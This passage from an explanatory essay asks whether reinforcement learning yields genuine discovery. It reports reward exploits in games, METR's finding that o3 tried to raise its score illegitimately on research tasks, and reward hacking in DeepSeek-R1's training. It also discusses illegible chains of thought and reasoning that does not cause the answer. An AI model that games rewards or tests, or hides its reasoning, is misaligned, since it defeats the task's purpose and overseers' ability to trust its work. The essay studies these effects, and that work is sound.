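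Researchers could then allow more attempts until the earlier versions began to succeed. If the version before reinforcement learning found the same proof with ten times as many attempts, training would have reduced the number of attempts needed to find a proof that was already within reach. If it found nothing with a million times as many, the case for a new ability would be much stronger, but at three hours an attempt that test is impractical. A test that requires less computation is to take a finished proof, stop just before its decisive step, and measure how often the earlier version supplies that step. The opening of the proof is a large hint, so success would not mean that the earlier version could have found the whole argument. Repeated failure would suggest that the step itself, and not only the long chain of reasoning around it, came from later training.

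Even the pretrained version may reflect reinforcement learning, because recent web text contains answers by models trained on rewards, and a new model can learn their habits by imitation, as in distillation. To rule this out, developers would have to pretrain on text written before such models existed, or filter out the models' writing. Specialists could then compare the successful proofs without knowing which version wrote each one, and judge whether those found only after reinforcement learning contain a method missing from the rest.

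## Reward exploits and unreadable reasoning as evidence of discovery

Programs trained by reinforcement learning sometimes behave in ways that no human teacher would have shown them. They may collect reward while defeating the purpose of the task, or write reasoning that nobody can follow. Either could be a sign of discovery, since imitation is unlikely to produce it. The case is stronger for exploits because they measurably raise the score, whereas strange reasoning text can appear alongside correct answers without having helped to produce them.

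### Exploits in games

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used the points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, timing its laps to hit the targets as they came back, while it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

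In 2019 OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. When the hiders began locking the ramps in place, the seekers exploited a flaw in the simulated physics that let agents push themselves along even when they were off the floor. A seeker standing on a box could grip it and ride it to the shelter. The hiders also found a flaw, which they used to force ramps out of the playing area.

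These exploits fit every step of the argument for discovery, since the agents learned them from a score without any demonstration. They also count as strategies, because the agents used them repeatedly across a whole class of situations. They best fit the second of the three senses of "could not demonstrate". The designers had not thought of riding a box, but they understood it as soon as they saw it and could have steered an agent through it themselves.

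However, the argument doesn't depend on whether a strategy is good, so it applies equally to a brilliant strategy and one that ruins the race. The same kind of process produced move 37 and the circling boat. People admire move 37 because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what Go players want, whereas the boat was rewarded for something that usually accompanies good racing. Exploits are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can discover strategies, but they give no reason to expect those strategies to be useful.

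### Exploits by reasoning models

Language models also exploit rewards, and on some tasks they do so often. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to raise its score illegitimately in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see how the research tasks were scored.

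These rates measure how often o3 cheated, not whether its methods were new. Programmers have long discussed online how code can pass a test without solving the underlying problem, so the base model's training data probably included such discussions. A language model's exploit is therefore weaker evidence of discovery than the hide-and-seek agents' box riding, since those agents had no human examples to learn from.

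*DeepSeek-R1* gives an example in which the checker was a reward model for helpfulness. During training, the reward rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, and it used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. These trends alone do not show what the model had learned. It may have found a flaw in the reward model, or training for helpfulness may have displaced some of its programming skill.

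### Mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training on several languages, especially those two. When training R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.

Under GRPO, a small difference in the language reward can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, but half are entirely in the right language and the other half are only 98% in it. The mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with half its answers right and half wrong gets the same advantages. On problems the model has mastered, training would therefore discourage a few foreign words as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer on problems the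 model solves half the time.

DeepSeek tested the effect of rewarding consistent language on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. The experiment does not show how much the reward would have lowered the scores of R1-Zero, which was nearly a hundred times larger. But if mixing languages were an important discovery, the small model's scores would probably have fallen more when the reward discouraged it.

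Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training when models begin to mix languages. They gave models the MATH-500 problems in Chinese and in English and counted switches between the languages, ignoring formulas. The table gives the results for Chinese.

| Model | Training so far | Problems with at least one switch |
|---|---|---|
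| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and learning from human preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and learning from human preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with the language reward | 27.1% |

None of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of English problems, so nearly all the mixing was English words in Chinese reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers mixing, though they call the claim preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. The Qwen figures support this conclusion better than the DeepSeek figures, in which R1-Zero mixed less than R1. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took each model's most probable next token, while DeepSeek sampled differently. The pretrained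 Qwen model already mixed languages on about one problem in seven, so this behavior was also accessible before RLVR.

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems. The same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers think accuracy rose because the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions but still tends to switch to English.

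The drop on MATH-500 shows that the model relied on English words, but not necessarily that reasoning in two languages is better than reasoning in one. It borrowed phrases such as "wait a minute", which may prompt it to check a step, so banning English may also have suppressed checking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself could hurt performance. A model cannot adapt to a ban imposed after training, whereas DeepSeek's model could learn to reason in one language, which may be why its mathematics did not get worse.

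Li and colleagues then tested individual switches by having the model finish the same solution with and without a switch at a given point. They recorded whether the switch turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. A small network trained on these results learned to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help. Letting this network block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 points on the examination questions, although the gains varied a lot between runs. Training with rewards had evidently not taught the model the best times to switch.

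Much of the language mixing is easy to understand. The model often used English for technical terms such as "undefined", which is one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two. Bilingual people borrow words in the same way and could demonstrate it, but they could not easily tell which borrowings would help the model. The model also tended to switch languages completely when it was stuck, but it usually still failed to solve the problem.

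*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. The mix of scripts in the models' reasoning also closely matched the mix in their internal activity. This suggests that models drift towards the languages they already process best. If so, language mixing comes more from pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

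### Odd words and illegible passages

Other reasoning text is harder to explain. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, discusses words such as "vantage" and "marinade" that appear in a model's reasoning where they make little sense. These words became much more common during capabilities training, but their meanings changed with context and never became fixed. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that some unusual terms took on new meanings during o3's reinforcement learning, while others appeared in text it called degenerate.

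Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 reasoning models. Most of them, though not Anthropic's Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, and then gave readable answers. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But across repeated attempts at the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to be correct.

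The two results are compatible. An illegible passage may contain a calculation that the rest of the solution depends on, so removing it hurts performance, even though a readable version would have worked equally well. The model may also do badly without the illegible parts because it has never had to continue from text with gaps.

Such text has three main explanations. The first is that the model has developed a useful shorthand, in line with Karpathy's speculation about a private language. A word could come to stand for an idea that takes a whole sentence in English, and training would reinforce this use if it led to more correct answers.

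The second explanation, known as vestigial reasoning, is that the text is harmless and left over from earlier in training. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever accompanies success, whether or not it causes it. Suppose that early in training, attempts that open with a certain phrase succeed 30% of the time and other attempts 10%, perhaps because the phrase tends to come before more careful work. Training makes the phrase more common. Later the model succeeds 90% of the time with or without it. Attempts with and without the phrase then have the same average advantage, so the reward for correct answers does not remove the phrase, and it remains.

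A length penalty would favor dropping such leftovers, but R1-Zero had only a maximum length. Leftovers can also disappear for other reasons. For example, GRPO completely removed the word "wait" from the outputs of Kou and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model.

The third explanation is damage from the training itself. Basic GRPO does not single out useful steps, so a stray foreign word or meaningless phrase in a correct solution also becomes more probable. These errors could accumulate over many updates, particularly if developers sample at a high temperature, which produces more stray tokens. They may eventually lower accuracy, unlike a harmless leftover.

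### Whether the reasoning causes the answer

The vestigial explanation applies to ordinary prose as much as to strange words. A chain of thought can be fluent and sensible even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how common this is after RLVR. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle from Reasoning Gym.

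Their main measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut a chain of thought off after each token in turn, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached. If pₖ is this probability after k tokens and p_T the probability after all T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is already 90% sure of its answer at the first token and is still 90% sure at the last, CIR is zero and the reasoning made no difference. If its confidence jumps only at the end, CIR is high.

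A second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain of thought. The researchers delete the answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

Accuracy improved with training, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was largely fixed before it started to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

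CIR can be low even when the reasoning was useful. If a model works out the answer in the first 200 tokens of a 1,000-token chain and uses the other 800 to check it, only a fifth of the comparisons can show a large difference. Such checking is unlikely to explain the falls, though, because Yu and colleagues found that CIR and SR tended to rise on tasks where the reasoning grew longer.

In a more direct test, they trained another copy of the model in the same way but made it answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning model finished with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the copy did about as well, with an average accuracy about 5 percentage points higher. On tasks where either measure finished high, the reasoning model gained about 18 points more than the copy. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved the model's answers on the first group of tasks without finding a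 useful way to reason in writing.

On one of these tasks, the model had to apply a list of operations to a matrix. Its accuracy rose while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed the intermediate matrices. Yu and colleagues think the model had learned shortcuts. Such a shortcut could be a strategy that nobody could demonstrate, carried out inside the network, but the written reasoning doesn't show what it is. Finding out would require examining the network or testing it on carefully chosen matrices.

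The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a few worked explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning, using eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero. They left out the final answers, so the model could learn only how to reason about the tasks. With no explanations, CIR ended at about 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy at about 30%. With 64 explanations, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and the runs with more explanations reached accuracies of roughly 50% to 63%.

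On these tasks, demonstrations supplied a better strategy than the model found through trial and error. This is the opposite of what the argument for discovery would suggest, although o3-mini had itself learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The result also fits the earlier evidence that a model needs a promising habit to start from. Tasks that began with higher CIR and SR tended to finish with higher values of both.

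In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the reward. Either addition generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The model evidently did not need its unused and vague reasoning to be accurate, since it could do about as well with clear reasoning that it relied on.

The main results come from a small model and short puzzles, many of which it could learn to answer directly. A large model is much less likely to solve an olympiad problem without its written steps. So although the experiment shows that a rise in accuracy under RLVR is not enough to prove that the reasoning caused it, R1-Zero's long chains of thought may still have been useful.

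### Telling a shorthand from noise

Strange text is evidence of a new strategy only if it helps the model in a way that its ordinary text does not. Researchers cannot determine this just by reading the text, but they can test it by changing the text, because the three explanations predict different results.

| Change to the odd passage | Useful shorthand | Harmless leftover | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
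| Delete it | Accuracy falls | No change | No change or a rise |
| Replace it with an odd passage from another problem | Accuracy falls | No change | No change |
| Replace it with a correct plain-English version | Accuracy holds, but the text gets longer | No change | No change or a rise |

Each of these changes needs a control. Deleting anything from a chain of thought leaves the model with text unlike its own, so researchers should also delete ordinary passages of the same length and compare the drops in performance. If swapping in an unrelated passage does no harm but deleting the passage does, the model may be using the extra tokens only as time to compute, which would be a useful trick but would mean the words have no meaning.

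Li and colleagues' language ban and Jose's deletions are tests of this kind. Both showed that models sometimes depend on odd-looking text, but not that the text contains a problem-solving method that people lack. If a plain-English version works as well, the model has found a new notation for a strategy that a person could write down. The notation can still matter a great deal, because using less text for each step leaves room for more steps within the same length limit.

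If no plain-English version works, the text may contain something that humans can neither produce nor follow, or the translator may have mistranslated it. One test is to give the passage to a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. If the passage helps that copy solve the problem, it contains information the earlier model could already use. If it helps only the trained model, and passages from other problems don't help that model, then training has probably given the words a new meaning.
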